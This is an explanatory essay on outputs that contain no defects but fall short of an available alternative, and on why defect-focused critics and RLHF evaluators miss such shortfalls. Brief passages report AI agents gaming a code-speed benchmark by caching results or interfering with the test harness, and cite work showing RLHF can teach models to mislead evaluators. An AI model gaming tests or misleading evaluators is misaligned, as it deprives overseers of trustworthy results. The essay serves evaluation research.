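# Outputs with no defects that are worse than an available alternative, and how evaluators can judge them

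## Can a plan with no errors be a bad plan?

Reviewers of papers, designs and plans spend much of their effort looking for mistakes. But work with no mistakes can still be much worse than something else the same people could have done with the same time and money, and a search for mistakes does not reveal this. This matters for training AI systems because developers train many of them on human judgements of their outputs, and researchers have begun to give the judges AI assistants designed to point out errors.

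Suppose a medical charity can pay for only one research programme this year. Programme A would measure how often a standard blood test gives wrong results in an age group that earlier studies left out. Programme B would test whether a cheaper alternative could replace the standard blood test. Both programmes are sound and cost the same. On the charity's own scale, A has an expected value of 3 and B has an expected value of 12 (an expected value is the average over the possible results, each weighted by its probability). A reviewer receives only the proposal for A. She checks the sample size, statistics and timetable and correctly finds no errors, and the charity funds A.

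A *defect* is a specific error or failing that someone can point to in the output itself, such as a sample too small to support the conclusion. Proposal A is *defect-free*: the reviewer, with whatever help she has, can identify no defect in it. An *available alternative* is another output that the same people could have produced for the same task with the same resources, and B is one. The *opportunity cost* of funding A is the value of the best available alternative that the charity gives up by doing so, here 12. The *shortfall* is that value minus the value of what the charity chose:

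shortfall = 12 − 3 = 9

Every choice, including the right one, has an opportunity cost. If the charity had funded B, it would have given up A, at an opportunity cost of 3. The same subtraction would then have given a shortfall of −9, which is not a loss because only a positive shortfall is.

Economists call the value of the next-best use of a resource its opportunity cost. Henderson's *Opportunity Cost* gives the example of a student who pays $2,000 in tuition while the government adds $5,000. The student could also have earned $15,000 in a job that year, so the true cost is $22,000, not $7,000. An auditor could confirm that every bill is correct and still miss the $15,000.

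Programme A is therefore a bad plan only by comparison. It has some value, and a charity with no other use for the money would be right to pay for it.

### Hidden errors and omissions

A shortfall is easy to confuse with a hidden defect, which is an error that the output contains but the evaluator has missed. Hidden defects are fairly common. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI models trained to criticise answers found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that had been rated "flawless". An output with a hidden defect can count as defect-free for one evaluator but not for a better-equipped one, who can find the error by searching more thoroughly. Even a reviewer with unlimited time and perfect expertise in blood tests would find no error in the proposal for Programme A, because it contains none.

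Some omissions are defects too. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that was asked to summarise the setting of a story and answered that it took place in a medieval kingdom. The story took place in the video game Minecraft, and the critique was that the answer should have mentioned a video game. This omission is easy to name because the question and the story together determine what a full answer contains. By contrast, neither the proposal for Programme A nor the charity's call for proposals shows that the answer should have been Programme B.

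A reviewer can describe any shortfall as an omission, such as "the proposal fails to consider a cheaper test". But she can only write that sentence if she already knows of B and has some idea what it is worth, which means she is comparing two programmes. The author of the summary can fix its omission by adding the words "video game", whereas no edit to A turns it into B.

### When is an alternative available?

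The shortfall is 9 only if B was a real option for the charity, as it would have been if the charity had both proposals. If the only team it could hire had nobody who could develop a new test, the right comparison is with the best thing that team could have done, which may be worth 4 and leave a shortfall of 1. If nobody had thought of B, the charity would have had to spend part of its budget finding it. If that would have cut B's value from 12 to 9, the shortfall is 6.

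Economists have long disagreed about how far cost depends on the person choosing. James Buchanan takes the strictest view in the third chapter of *Cost and Choice*, available on Econlib, an online economics library. He holds that cost in a theory of choice is the enjoyment the decision-maker expects to forgo, which exists only in that person's mind at the moment of choice and which nobody else can measure. He contrasts this with an objective notion that goes back to Adam Smith's example of hunters who need one day to kill a deer and two to kill a beaver. A beaver therefore costs two deer, and any onlooker can calculate this. On Buchanan's view, no reviewer could ever arrive at a shortfall of 9. Econlib's *musings on opportunity cost* rejects his view as a fallacy, arguing that the act of choosing is fleeting and psychological, while cost is something different.

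For judging outputs, it seems best to combine both views. Buchanan is right that the options depend on who is choosing and when. But the options' values must be on a scale the evaluator can also use, or she couldn't tell a good choice from a poor one.

His insistence on the moment of choice also guards against hindsight. Suppose B has a one in five chance of a result worth 60 and otherwise yields nothing. Its expected value is 12, although it will usually fail. A failure would not show that the charity should have funded A.

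### How AI systems learn from human judgement

An AI system in training is a *policy*, a rule for producing outputs. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from the history so far (everything the system has observed and done) to a probability distribution over its next action. For a chatbot, the history is the conversation and the next action is the next piece of text. Training adjusts the policy to increase its *reward*, a numerical score for its behaviour.

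A video game's score can serve as the reward, but a research plan has no score, so Leike and colleagues propose learning one from people. Human evaluators judge some of the policy's outputs, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict those judgements. The policy then trains on the predictions, so the evaluators don't have to judge every output. For language models, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Evaluators can also compare outputs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, mentions the comparative information that raters provide when they contrast different responses. These comparisons cover only the responses that the raters are shown.

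The reward model is likely to overlook whatever the evaluators systematically overlook. This is why evaluators are given a *critic*, a model or person that points out defects in one output. McAleese and colleagues' critic takes a question and an answer and comments on problems in the answer, tying each comment to a quotation from it. Human judgement with this kind of help is *AI-assisted evaluation*. AI critics have also been used outside training. At AAAI-26, an AI conference, a system took less than a day to write one review for each of the 22,977 papers under full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) found that authors and committee members preferred these reviews to human ones on technical accuracy, among other criteria.

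*Recursive reward modelling* extends the method to tasks that people cannot judge unaided. Developers first train a model on a task that people can judge. That model then helps people judge a second model's outputs on a harder task, the second model helps them judge a third on a still harder task, and so on. A helper can write critiques, summarise long material or supply background. In an example from Leike and colleagues that is close to the charity's case, a model runs experiments and writes a research paper, and a helper reviews whether the experiments were done correctly and whether the paper is clear, interesting, novel and faithful to the results.

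Some of those questions go beyond errors, since a correct paper can be dull, but none covers whether the same resources could have produced a better paper. Leike and colleagues warn that when an evaluation is split into parts, the parts have to be exhaustive, because the new model might optimise any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. Helpers who look only for defects neglect the output's value relative to its alternatives.

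The scheme assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. The same paper cites the problem of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding such a trip can take exponentially long, while checking a proposed one is quick. But this only checks that the trip is valid. If the task is to find the shortest such trip, the checker must also rule out shorter ones, and no known method can do that quickly in every case. A valid trip that is twice as long as necessary is like Programme A.

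In the paper's logical notation, unassisted evaluation is ∃x φ(x), meaning that the policy looks for an output x that the evaluator accepts. With a helper, the formula becomes ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), meaning that the evaluator must still accept x after any response y the helper could give. If y can only be a claim about an error in x, Programme A passes. If y can also be a rival output, and φ(x, y) then requires x to be worth at least as much as y, Programme A fails when the helper offers Programme B. So recursive reward modelling can catch a shortfall, depending on what the developers train the helpers to do.

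Much of this is still a proposal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier AI lab using oversight protocols of this kind in production. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) compares recursive reward modelling, debate between AI systems, and the scoring of intermediate reasoning steps, and calls it premature to rank them for AI agents in production.

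### Why the problem grows as policies improve

Write the value of an output as V = U − D, where U is what the output would be worth with its defects repaired and D is what the defects cost. The difference between two outputs a and b is then

V(b) − V(a) = [U(b) − U(a)] + [D(a) − D(b)]

Even a perfect search for defects measures only the second bracket. Suppose the first bracket is 9, as with the two programmes. If a weak policy writes careless drafts, the second bracket might be 27. Defects then account for three quarters of the difference, and an evaluator who looks only at defects will usually pick the better draft. If a stronger policy reduces the second bracket to 1, defects account for only a tenth of the difference.

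Some evidence suggests that policies do move in this direction. Saunders and colleagues report that human labellers found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of outputs from their weakest models and more than 30% of outputs from their best. McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert bugs into code, partly because many unaltered answers would contain no severe problem for a critic to learn from.

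Neither observation proves that the defects are gone. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) argues that training on human feedback can teach a model to mislead its evaluators, in which case D stays high while evaluators find fewer defects. People also give better policies harder tasks, where obvious errors may well return. The argument is safest when the kind of task is fixed, the policy has become reliable at it, and the evaluators can check its work.

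On such a task the shortfall can also grow in absolute terms, because which alternatives are available depends on what the chooser can do. In training, the chooser is the policy, which may be able to write proposals the evaluator has never thought of. Programme A has no shortfall if the policy can produce nothing better, but the same proposal has a shortfall of 9 once the policy can produce Programme B.

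## How much can be lost when nothing is wrong?

The charity's shortfall of 9 came from two invented values. But in some fields, someone has already found a better answer and evaluators can measure both answers on the same scale, so they don't have to guess what the better one would have been worth.

### Correct code that runs slowly

A program can return the right result on every test and still take ten times as long as it needs to. In *GSO*, Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) used real cases of this to build a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. They searched the histories of open-source software projects for changes that expert programmers had made to speed up the code, and kept 102 from ten projects. An AI agent, here a language model that can edit files and run commands, receives the code from before the expert's change and a test that times it, and has three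 hours to make the code faster. The prompt, which Epoch AI's *GSO* page reproduces, also includes instructions to leave the code's behaviour unchanged and not to tune it to the inputs in that one test.

To succeed, the agent's version must pass the correctness tests and reach at least 95% of the speed of the expert's version. If there are n timing tests, and the agent's and the expert's versions take times A and E on each, the relative speed is

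S = n / (sum of A/E over the n tests)

Suppose the expert's version takes 2 seconds on each of two tests, and the agent's version takes 4 seconds on one and 2 on the other. The ratios are 2 and 1, so S = 2/3, and the agent fails even though its code is correct and may be much faster than the original. S is a harmonic mean, which keeps one very good result from hiding a bad one. Shetty and colleagues give the example of code that becomes 1,000 times as fast on one test and drops to a tenth of its speed on another. The more usual geometric mean of those two speedups is 10, while the harmonic mean is about 0.2.

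Claude 4.0, the best model when the benchmark came out in May 2025, succeeded on 70% of tasks when its code only had to be correct, but on fewer than 5% when it also had to meet the speed requirement. So on roughly two thirds of tasks, it wrote code that passed the correctness tests but was slower than an expert had already shown to be possible.

Some of that code would not have satisfied a careful reviewer. Agents often tweaked compiler settings or added shortcuts that worked only for particular inputs, and a reviewer might well call such a shortcut a defect. But she would find nothing to object to in a clean, correct edit that makes the code faster, just as with Programme A, even if the expert's version is three times as fast as the edited code.

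The success rate does not measure the size of the loss, since code at 94% of the expert's speed and code at 10% both count as failures. Shetty and colleagues point out that an agent could find a bottleneck the expert missed, so the best possible code may be faster than the expert's.

The expert's version may not have been an *available* alternative for these agents. When Shetty and colleagues gave o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, a written description of the expert's strategy, its success rate on a single attempt still reached only 5.7%. On many tasks the model probably could not have produced the expert's version, so the gap between its output and the expert's would overstate how far it fell short of what it could have done.

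Another of their experiments is closer to the definition because it holds the resources roughly fixed. A single attempt of up to 400 steps succeeded on 1.96% of tasks for o4-mini and 4.95% for Claude 3.5. With eight separate attempts of up to 50 steps each, also 400 in total, at least one attempt succeeded on 8.82% and 11.76% of tasks, respectively. So these agents could have succeeded on more tasks with the same number of steps if someone had timed all eight versions and picked the fastest.

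Scores have risen a lot since then. GSO's winter update (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%. In the results table on Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* page, Claude Opus 4.7 leads with 44.1%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 on its high setting with 42.4% and GPT-5.5 with 40.2%. Even the leading model misses the target on more than half of the tasks, though developers have released stronger models since, so the current best score may well be higher.

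Comparing code on speed alone rewards deceptive optimisations, such as storing results so that the test times a lookup instead of the real work, or interfering with the program that runs the tests. Someone therefore still has to look for defects, and the GSO leaderboard now has a second column that deducts points for these tricks.

Other benchmarks use different reference points. KernelBench tests models on writing kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips. It counts how many are both correct and faster by a chosen factor than the standard code in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. A kernel that beats PyTorch may still be far from the best possible. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speed-up by the expert's, so a patch that makes the code twice as fast scores 0.2 if the expert's patch made it ten times as fast. Unlike a pass mark of 95%, this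 score gives partial credit and shows the size of the loss. SWE-Perf measures how much running time a patch saves over the original code and reports the expert's saving alongside it.

### Valid plans and safe chess moves

Automated planning, an older branch of AI, separates the two kinds of judgement completely. A planning program takes a starting situation, a list of possible actions with their costs, and a goal, and looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A second program, the validator, then checks step by step that each action is possible when its turn comes and that the goal holds at the end. A plan that passes has about as strong a guarantee against defects as any field offers.

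The International Planning Competition has used a different measure to rank programs that may return any valid plan. It divides the cost of the best known plan by the cost of the plan submitted:

score = C* / C

Suppose a van has to deliver three parcels, and the best known plan does it in 20 km. A program submits a plan in which the van returns to the depot after each delivery and covers 50 km, 30 km more than the best known plan. Every parcel arrives and the validator accepts the plan, but its score, the best known distance divided by its own, is only 20/50 = 0.4.

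If someone later finds a 16 km route, the same plan's score drops to 0.32. The validator's verdict does not change, because it depends only on the plan and the rules. The score also depends on which other plans people have found, so it can only measure the loss against the best plan found so far.

Chess players make the same kind of measurement with a chess engine, a program that searches many moves ahead and rates the position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn's value. A move's loss is the engine's rating after its own best move minus its rating after the move played. Suppose White can win the opposing queen without giving anything up, which the engine rates at +900, but instead makes a quiet developing move that keeps a small advantage of +100. The quiet move is legal, exposes no piece and creates no weakness, but it loses 800 centipawns because White could have won the queen.

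Two difficulties from the charity's case also apply here. One is availability, since a beginner may have had no chance of finding a combination that the engine finds by searching twelve moves ahead. The other is the scale of value. A player who drops from +1,200 to +700 loses 500 centipawns but will almost certainly still win, whereas the same loss from +100 to −400 may decide the game. If winning is what counts, it makes more sense to convert the ratings into chances of winning before subtracting.

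### The portable air conditioner

Ordinary products rarely come with an engine or an expert's version to compare against. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, tried to measure how far one such product fell short. His 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, is about the top-rated new air conditioner on Amazon, a portable, single-hose unit with an average of 4.7 stars out of 5.

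The unit draws in air from the room, splits it into two streams and pumps heat from one stream to the other. It blows the cool stream back into the room and the hot stream out of the window through the hose. This pulls warm outside air in through gaps elsewhere in the house, which undoes some of the cooling. With a second hose, the unit could use outside air to carry the heat away, and no room air would have to leave. Wentworth found no review that mentioned the incoming warm air, even among the one-star reviews. He accepted that the unit cools a room, but claimed that buyers would pay the small extra cost of a second hose if they understood the problem.

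The air conditioner is a less clear example than the blood tests because the incoming air is partly a hidden defect, one that someone who knows the physics can identify in the unit itself. But every air conditioner wastes some energy, and whether this waste makes the unit a bad buy depends on how well a two-hose version would cool and what it would cost.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thought that Wentworth had greatly exaggerated the loss. He gave his calculation in a signed comment under johnswentworth's *Preregistration* (2022), the post that announced a test of the claim. Each unit of air that leaves carries out heat in proportion to the difference between the exhaust and indoor temperatures. The air that replaces it brings back heat in proportion to the difference between the outdoor and indoor temperatures. The fraction of the cooling lost is therefore

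(outdoor − indoor) / (exhaust − indoor)

If it is 90°F outdoors and 80°F indoors and the exhaust is at 130°F, the loss is 10/50, or 20%. Christiano estimated a loss of 25–30% for cooling from 90°F to 80°F, which means a two-hose unit would produce a temperature difference 33–43% larger. He thought buyers overlooked much less than this, perhaps 10%, because they mostly judge an air conditioner by how cool it makes them and the room.

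The two also disagreed about the official American efficiency rating. Wentworth considered it worthless, while Christiano called the method basically reasonable. The rating gives 80% of the weight to a test at 83°F outdoors and 80°F indoors, where the incoming air is hardly warmer than the air it replaces, and 20% to a test at 95°F outdoors. With the exhaust at 130°F, Christiano's formula gives losses of 6% and 30% for the two tests, a weighted average of about 11%. A buyer comparing ratings would therefore see a smaller gap than she would experience on a hot day.

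In *Preregistration*, Wentworth planned to test his own one-hose unit in a bedroom of about 250 square feet, using a large cardboard tube as the second hose. He would measure how far the indoor temperature settled below the outdoor temperature. He predicted with about 90% confidence that the difference would be at least 50% larger with two hoses, and his best guess was that it would double.

Wentworth reported the outcome two months later in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022). With the fan on low, the room was 20.6°F cooler than outdoors with one hose and 22.7°F cooler with two, a gain of 10%. With the fan on high, the figures were 18.7°F and 22.2°F, a gain of 19%. Wentworth's main prediction was wrong, as he admitted at the start of the post, and so was Christiano's.

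Wentworth then looked at a control test with the air conditioner off. The room was still 13.1°F cooler than outdoors, so the unit had not caused most of the difference he had measured. He thought that cooler neighbouring rooms were probably the main reason and that the room was also slow to warm up. He therefore compared the indoor temperatures with the one in the control test. By this measure, with the fan on high, the unit cooled the room by 2.6°F with one hose and 5.1°F with two, close to the doubling he had expected. He warned readers to be suspicious of this result because he had not planned the analysis in advance.

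The control test took place in the evening, when it was 82°F outdoors instead of 85–88°F. This makes the unit's cooling look smaller with either hose arrangement, which inflates the ratio between them. One commenter instead subtracted the control's 13.1°F from the original differences and found a gain of about 60% with the fan on high and 30% with it on low.

| How to measure the cooling (fan on high) | One hose | Two hoses | Gain |
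|---|---|---|---|
| Below the outdoor temperature, as planned | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |
| The same, minus the 13.1°F with the unit off | 5.6°F | 9.1°F | about 60% |
| Below the indoor temperature with the unit off | 2.6°F | 5.1°F | about 100% |

The estimates of the shortfall in degrees are fairly close, although the percentages are far apart. Subtracting 13.1°F from both figures leaves the gap between them at 3.5°F. On indoor temperatures alone the gap is 2.5°F, because it was about 1°F warmer outdoors during the two-hose test. So the second hose added roughly 3°F of cooling that day. This figure is still uncertain. A commenter with experience of such measurements pointed out that a building takes about a day to respond to a change in heating or cooling, while Wentworth's tests lasted around an hour. The commenter's own experiment, with fairly expensive equipment, had an uncertainty of about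 1°C (1.8°F).

Wentworth found hoses on Amazon for about $20, or 4–7% of the price of a $300 to $500 machine. He wrote that he would begin to doubt that the hose was worth it only if the gain were well below 30%. His planned measure gave 10% and 19%, so his conclusion depends on the later analysis.

### Did the buyers lose anything?

Many people who replied agreed that two hoses cool better but denied that this made one hose a bad purchase. One commenter noted that the one-hose unit had cooled the room to about 66°F on a hot day, already colder than he liked, and asked why anyone should pay for more cooling. He had a point that day, because the room was only 68.9°F with the unit off. An extra 3°F of cooling is worth more in a hotter room, although several people said they used a portable unit only a few days a year.

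Engineers objected to the $20 figure. A manufacturer who adds a hose may also need a larger box, a second fan and more ducting, and both hoses have to fit in a narrow window opening. One commenter predicted that a one-hose machine with a hose tacked on would be a poor two-hose machine, and that reviewers would say so. Wentworth replied that a company could ship the hose separately for no more than the Amazon price. His own unit had a separate intake vent to which he could attach the cardboard tube, so owners of that model had a cheap alternative, though it was more awkward to set up. For machines without such a vent, $20 is probably too low.

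Some buyers knew about the difference in efficiency. One commenter knew that two-hose units were more efficient but bought a one-hose unit because it was cheaper, he could afford it before the hot weather ended, and he had to connect only one hose each time he moved it. If he described his priorities accurately, his shortfall was zero or less.

Another commenter, who had worked on American efficiency rules, agreed with Wentworth for a different reason. He argued that if a second hose adds $30 to a $200 machine and increases its cooling capacity by 25%, the price rises by only 15%, so the buyer gets more cooling per dollar. Someone who needs little cooling should then buy a smaller two-hose unit. He admitted that this calculation ignores economies of scale, since a machine half the size costs more than half as much.

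The rarity of two-hose air conditioners does not show whether one-hose models meet buyers' needs. A Dutch commenter found that only 3 of the 694 models that a large online shop labelled as one-hose or two-hose had two hoses, and took this as strong evidence that the market gives people what they need. But two-hose models would also be rare if Wentworth's theory were right, since buyers will not pay to avoid a loss they do not notice.

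A later comment is evidently Christiano's, because it defends his original figure. In it he first stands by a loss of 25–30%, then raises it to 35–40% to allow for humidity. With the higher loss, a two-hose unit would cool 54–67% more than a one-hose unit, which is closer to Wentworth's doubling than Christiano's first prediction was. He still calls Wentworth's original language hyperbolic and says Wentworth misunderstood what many buyers want.

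### How common are unnoticed shortfalls?

The two men were less interested in air conditioners than in what the example implied about AI. *Preregistration* explains that if serious problems usually get noticed and fixed, developers can improve AI systems step by step as faults appear. But if serious problems often persist because nobody notices them, extra time helps much less, and researchers have to understand the systems well enough to know what to look for.

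A test of one air conditioner can't settle which of these views is right. Wentworth acknowledged before the test that he had cherry-picked the example, so a success would be weak evidence for his general claim, while a failure would count against it. Afterwards he argued that such products cannot be very rare, or he would not have found one. But someone who can choose from thousands of products could find one even if they were very rare, and a single find doesn't show whether one product in ten or one in a thousand is like this.

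Two years later he made a much stronger claim in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He wrote that if he researched any object in his house in depth, it would usually turn out to be bad in ways that he had not noticed and that would have been worth paying to fix. He believed this was normal for most goods. On his reading, Christiano thinks such cases are rare because quality is generally easy to check. If checking is easy, people can safely hand difficult work to others, including AI systems, and check the results.

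Several commenters said that this was not Christiano's view. His slogan is that verification is easier than generation, which is also the assumption behind recursive reward modelling. This can be true even if both are hard. One commenter who shares the view wrote that an unnoticed flaw in a refrigerator is irrelevant unless building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing the flaw. Another observed that Christiano thinks hiring is difficult because it is hard to tell whether someone is good at a job.

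Christiano's own writing from 2022 supports them. He began his first reply about the air conditioner by agreeing that people can easily paper over alignment problems instead of fixing them, even with a long time to try. He also agreed that there is a lot of "bullshit" in the world. He objected that Wentworth had trusted a clever argument over many buyers' reported experience without exploring the conflict. In the later discussion he said that he expected to miss important considerations about AI even after hundreds of hours of thought, and linked this to his view that verification is easier than generation. He did not claim in any of this that buyers seldom miss a better option. One commenter said that he did not reply to the 2024 post, and another noted that he had withdrawn from public discussion of AI safety after joining the US government.

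One commenter also questioned what "bad" means, suggesting that Wentworth's claim amounts to saying that anyone who spends enough effort on a product will find a way to improve it. Nearly everyone would agree with that, so the remaining disagreement would be about how much effort it takes. A buyer has far less time than a researcher, and her shortfall is smaller once the effort of searching is counted, as it was for the charity. The commenter added that research into popular products had mostly turned up good features he had not known about.

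Others pointed out that buyers can quickly check whether a chair is comfortable to sit on, which is the main thing they want from it. Wentworth answered that he had often gotten a sore neck because his chair, desk and screen were badly placed, and that it had taken him some time to work out why. He argued that easy checks seldom cover everything that matters. His example shows that such losses happen, but not how often.

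To find out, someone would have to choose products at random, study each one closely, and compare it with a version that could have been made at a similar price. Wentworth agreed that this would test his claim and said the obstacle was the cost of so many close studies. One commenter had already studied pens this way and thought Wentworth was right about them.

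## Why does a search for flaws fail to register the loss?

An output's shortfall is how much worse it is than an available alternative, so an evaluator who examines only that output can find every defect in it and learn nothing about its shortfall. For example, a researcher could study an air conditioner for a year and still not know its shortfall, because that also depends on what else the buyer could have bought for the same money.

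### A bag with nothing wrong in it

A small example of the knapsack problem from computer science shows the difference precisely. A trader can carry 10 kg to market. He packs a lamp that weighs 6 kg and will sell for $30, and leaves behind two clocks that weigh 5 kg each and will sell for $24 each.

A reviewer inspects the bag and correctly finds no defect. It is not too heavy, and neither clock fits in the remaining 4 kg. If the trader swapped the lamp for one clock, he would earn $24 instead of $30. He has also followed both obvious rules of thumb, because the lamp is the most valuable item he owns and the most valuable per kilogram.

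But the two clocks together weigh exactly 10 kg and sell for $48, which is $18 more than the bag is worth now. To earn the extra $18, the trader has to replace the lamp with both clocks. Any smaller change makes the bag too heavy or less valuable. A reviewer who tried one change at a time and stopped when none helped would leave the lamp in the bag.

Now suppose someone buys one of the clocks before the trader packs. He can't carry the lamp and the other clock together, so the lamp is the best he can do. The bag's weight, empty space and price are the same as before, but the $18 loss is gone. Nobody could tell the two situations apart by inspecting the bag, however thoroughly, because they differ only in what is outside it. Similarly, the proposal for Programme A could be worded identically whether or not anyone was able to carry out Programme B.

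### Showing that something better exists

Some claims are quick to check given the right piece of evidence, which computer scientists call a *certificate*. Claims that an answer has a defect usually have one. Saunders and colleagues trained models to criticise answers to several artificial tasks, including adding two six-digit numbers. In the addition task, a critique identifies a wrong digit and gives the correct value. In another task, the answer must satisfy a long list of logical conditions, and a critique identifies one that the answer breaks. A person can check either critique in seconds, however long it took to find.

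A better alternative has a short certificate too, which is the alternative itself. Anyone who sees the two clocks can add up their weights and prices. Finding the alternative may be much harder. Three items allow eight selections, counting the empty bag, but 50 items allow more than a quadrillion. Some methods are much faster than trying every selection, but none is known to be quick for every knapsack.

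As with the shortest round trip, it is usually much harder to show that nothing better exists. Nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every knapsack, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A yes-or-no question is in the class *NP* if every "yes" has a certificate that is quick to check, and in *co-NP* if every "no" has one. "Is this the most valuable bag?" is in co-NP because a better bag proves that the answer is no, but a "yes" may have no short proof.

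Proving that an output has no defects can be just as hard as proving that it has no better alternative, especially if the output is a large program. But a reviewer looking for bugs can at least read every line of the program, whereas she can't read every program that somebody could have written instead.

In an appendix, Saunders and colleagues use these classes to argue that critiques are a natural way to help human evaluators, who can recognise a good critique without having to think of it. The critique "Two clocks would fit, and they sell for $48" is easy to recognise as good, but a critic that looks only for errors in the bag will never produce it, as with the helpers in recursive reward modelling.

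### Upper bounds

Sometimes there is a short proof that little or nothing better exists. Suppose the trader could cut his goods into pieces and sell each piece at the same price per kilogram. The lamp is worth $5.00 per kilogram and the clocks $4.80. He would do best to fill the bag with the most valuable material first, taking the whole lamp and then 4 kg of clock:

6 × $5.00 + 4 × $4.80 = $49.20

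Any bag he could pack with whole items is also allowed when he can cut them up, so no real bag can be worth more than $49.20. This *upper bound* shows, without checking any other selection, that the two clocks are within 2.5% of the best possible value, since 48/49.2 is about 0.976. In this case we can also prove that they are the best choice. Every price is a multiple of $6, so the value of any bag is too, and the largest multiple of 6 below 49.2 is 48.

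By the same bound, choosing the lamp could lose the trader up to $19.20, but this doesn't prove that a better bag exists. If someone has already bought one of the clocks, the lamp is the best choice. The bound is still $49.20, because the trader needs only 4 kg of clock to reach it. A large gap between an output's value and the upper bound is a reason to keep looking for alternatives.

An expert's faster program or the best known delivery route shows that its level of quality can be reached, but an even better result may be possible. An upper bound on quality limits how much better that result could be. For the delivery van, the distance to the farthest customer gives a simple bound. If she lives 7.5 km from the depot, any route that starts and ends at the depot must be at least 15 km long, so a 16 km route is at most 7% longer than the shortest possible one.

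For research programmes, there is rarely a useful limit on how good the best alternative could be. If hospitals spend $2 million a year on the standard blood test, a cheaper test can't save them more than that. But this limits the savings from only one kind of programme, and a charity that funds research might do more good with a programme that has nothing to do with blood tests.

### Is there a best fridge?

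The trader at least knows what every item is worth. In the comments under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a reader asked whether advanced AI would be solving problems outside NP. Wentworth replied that most real-world problems are outside NP, and gave shopping for a fridge as an example.

He wants to know which fridge is best by his own long-term values. To put this question in NP, he would need to write a procedure that checks the answer. His version is a Boolean circuit (a network of logical operations on true-or-false inputs) that some input can satisfy if and only if a particular fridge is the best. He has no idea how to write one. He argues that even a perfect simulation of himself inside the circuit would not help, because his long-term values differ from the values he states and the ones his choices suggest. A mathematical proof from an AI that one fridge was best would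 not help either, because he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were correct.

Another commenter objected that choosing a fridge is not a computational problem, because nobody can describe a procedure for finding the best one, even a very slow procedure. Counting the ways to make a logical formula true is a hard computational problem, but anyone can describe how to do it. You try every combination and count the ones that work, although this may take an absurdly long time. If the buyer could write a function that quickly scored each fridge, the problem would be easy, since he could score them all and pick the highest. The commenter concluded that complexity classes have little to do with the difficulty of choosing a fridge.

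This objection seems right, but it doesn't help the buyer check his choice. The trader doesn't face the obstacle that Wentworth and his critic describe, because he can value any bag, though he may have too many to compare. The buyer may have only ten fridges to choose from but no reliable way to score them. The charity has both problems, because it can't list all the programmes it might fund or be sure what any of them is worth.

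A search for defects usually requires neither a complete account of the buyer's values nor an alternative for comparison. Almost every buyer would agree that a leaking fridge is defective, and they can notice the leak without seeing a second fridge. This is probably one reason reviewers rely on such searches. It also means that two fridges can pass the same inspection even though one suits the buyer far better.

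Another commenter described the same limit in software work. He can review a colleague's finished feature much faster than he could have built it, but he often can't tell whether it was the right feature to build without knowing the plan for the whole project. Even after seeing the finished project, he may not know whether it was the right direction for the company. Each successive judgement depends on a wider range of alternatives, fewer of which are visible in the code.

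### Ties at the top of the scale

The main experiments by Saunders and colleagues show what happens when evaluators record only flaws. The models they used in 2022 were much weaker than today's, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest, but the rating rules are still useful.

The task was to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. Human labellers rated each answer from 1 to 7 and wrote down its flaws. They had to name at least one flaw in any answer they rated below 7. *Critiqueability* is a yes-or-no label for whether an answer contains any flaws, and an answer with no critique counted as uncritiqueable. The instructions told labellers to write specific critiques rather than broad ones like "This answer could be better". Labellers also marked each flaw as minor, medium, major or critical, with each level meant to be about twice as severe as the one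 below.

These rules make sense for teaching a model to write useful critiques, because vague complaints don't help. But they give a labeller no way to record in her rating that a summary is free of flaws and still worse than another one. With no flaw to name, she has to give it a 7. Only the separate ranking of the answers, which the labellers also provided, could show a preference between two such summaries. In the formula V = U − D, severity measures part of D, the value lost to defects, but not U, the value the output would have without them.

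Saunders and colleagues then tested whether a model's critiques help people find more flaws. They chose this task partly because an earlier trial with comparisons had been harder to run. Labellers read a question and a summary and wrote as many critiques as they could. Half of them also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could use or edit. On the model's own summaries, labellers without help found something to criticise in 54% of cases and gave an average rating of 5.6, compared with 78% and 4.9 for labellers with help.

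For some summaries, the researchers had asked the writers to hide a flaw. Labellers found it 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's help. The writers judged 73% of the unassisted critiques valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so the help added many critiques without making them noticeably less reliable. Most of the model's critiques pointed to omissions like the missing video game, which a reader can find by checking the summary against the passage.

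A critic can therefore find flaws in many outputs that looked defect-free, but it can't distinguish between the outputs that remain, such as the 30% or more from the best models that drew no criticism. In this experiment, labellers had no critique for 22% of the model's summaries even with help. Some of those summaries must have been clearer or more useful than others, but a method based only on critiques gives them all the same top rank.

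Such ties quickly become more common as policies improve. Suppose an evaluator compares two outputs by their defects, and each output has the same independent chance of being defect-free. If that chance is 30%, both are defect-free in 9% of pairs. At 60%, both are defect-free in 36% of pairs, and at 90%, in 81%. Ties are probably even more common when both outputs answer the same question, because an easy question makes both likely to be defect-free.

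### Telling answers apart without explaining why

A model may also be able to detect a difference that it fails to put into words as a critic. Saunders and colleagues compare this with recognising a cat in a photograph, which most people can do at once, though they would struggle to explain why the animal is not a dog.

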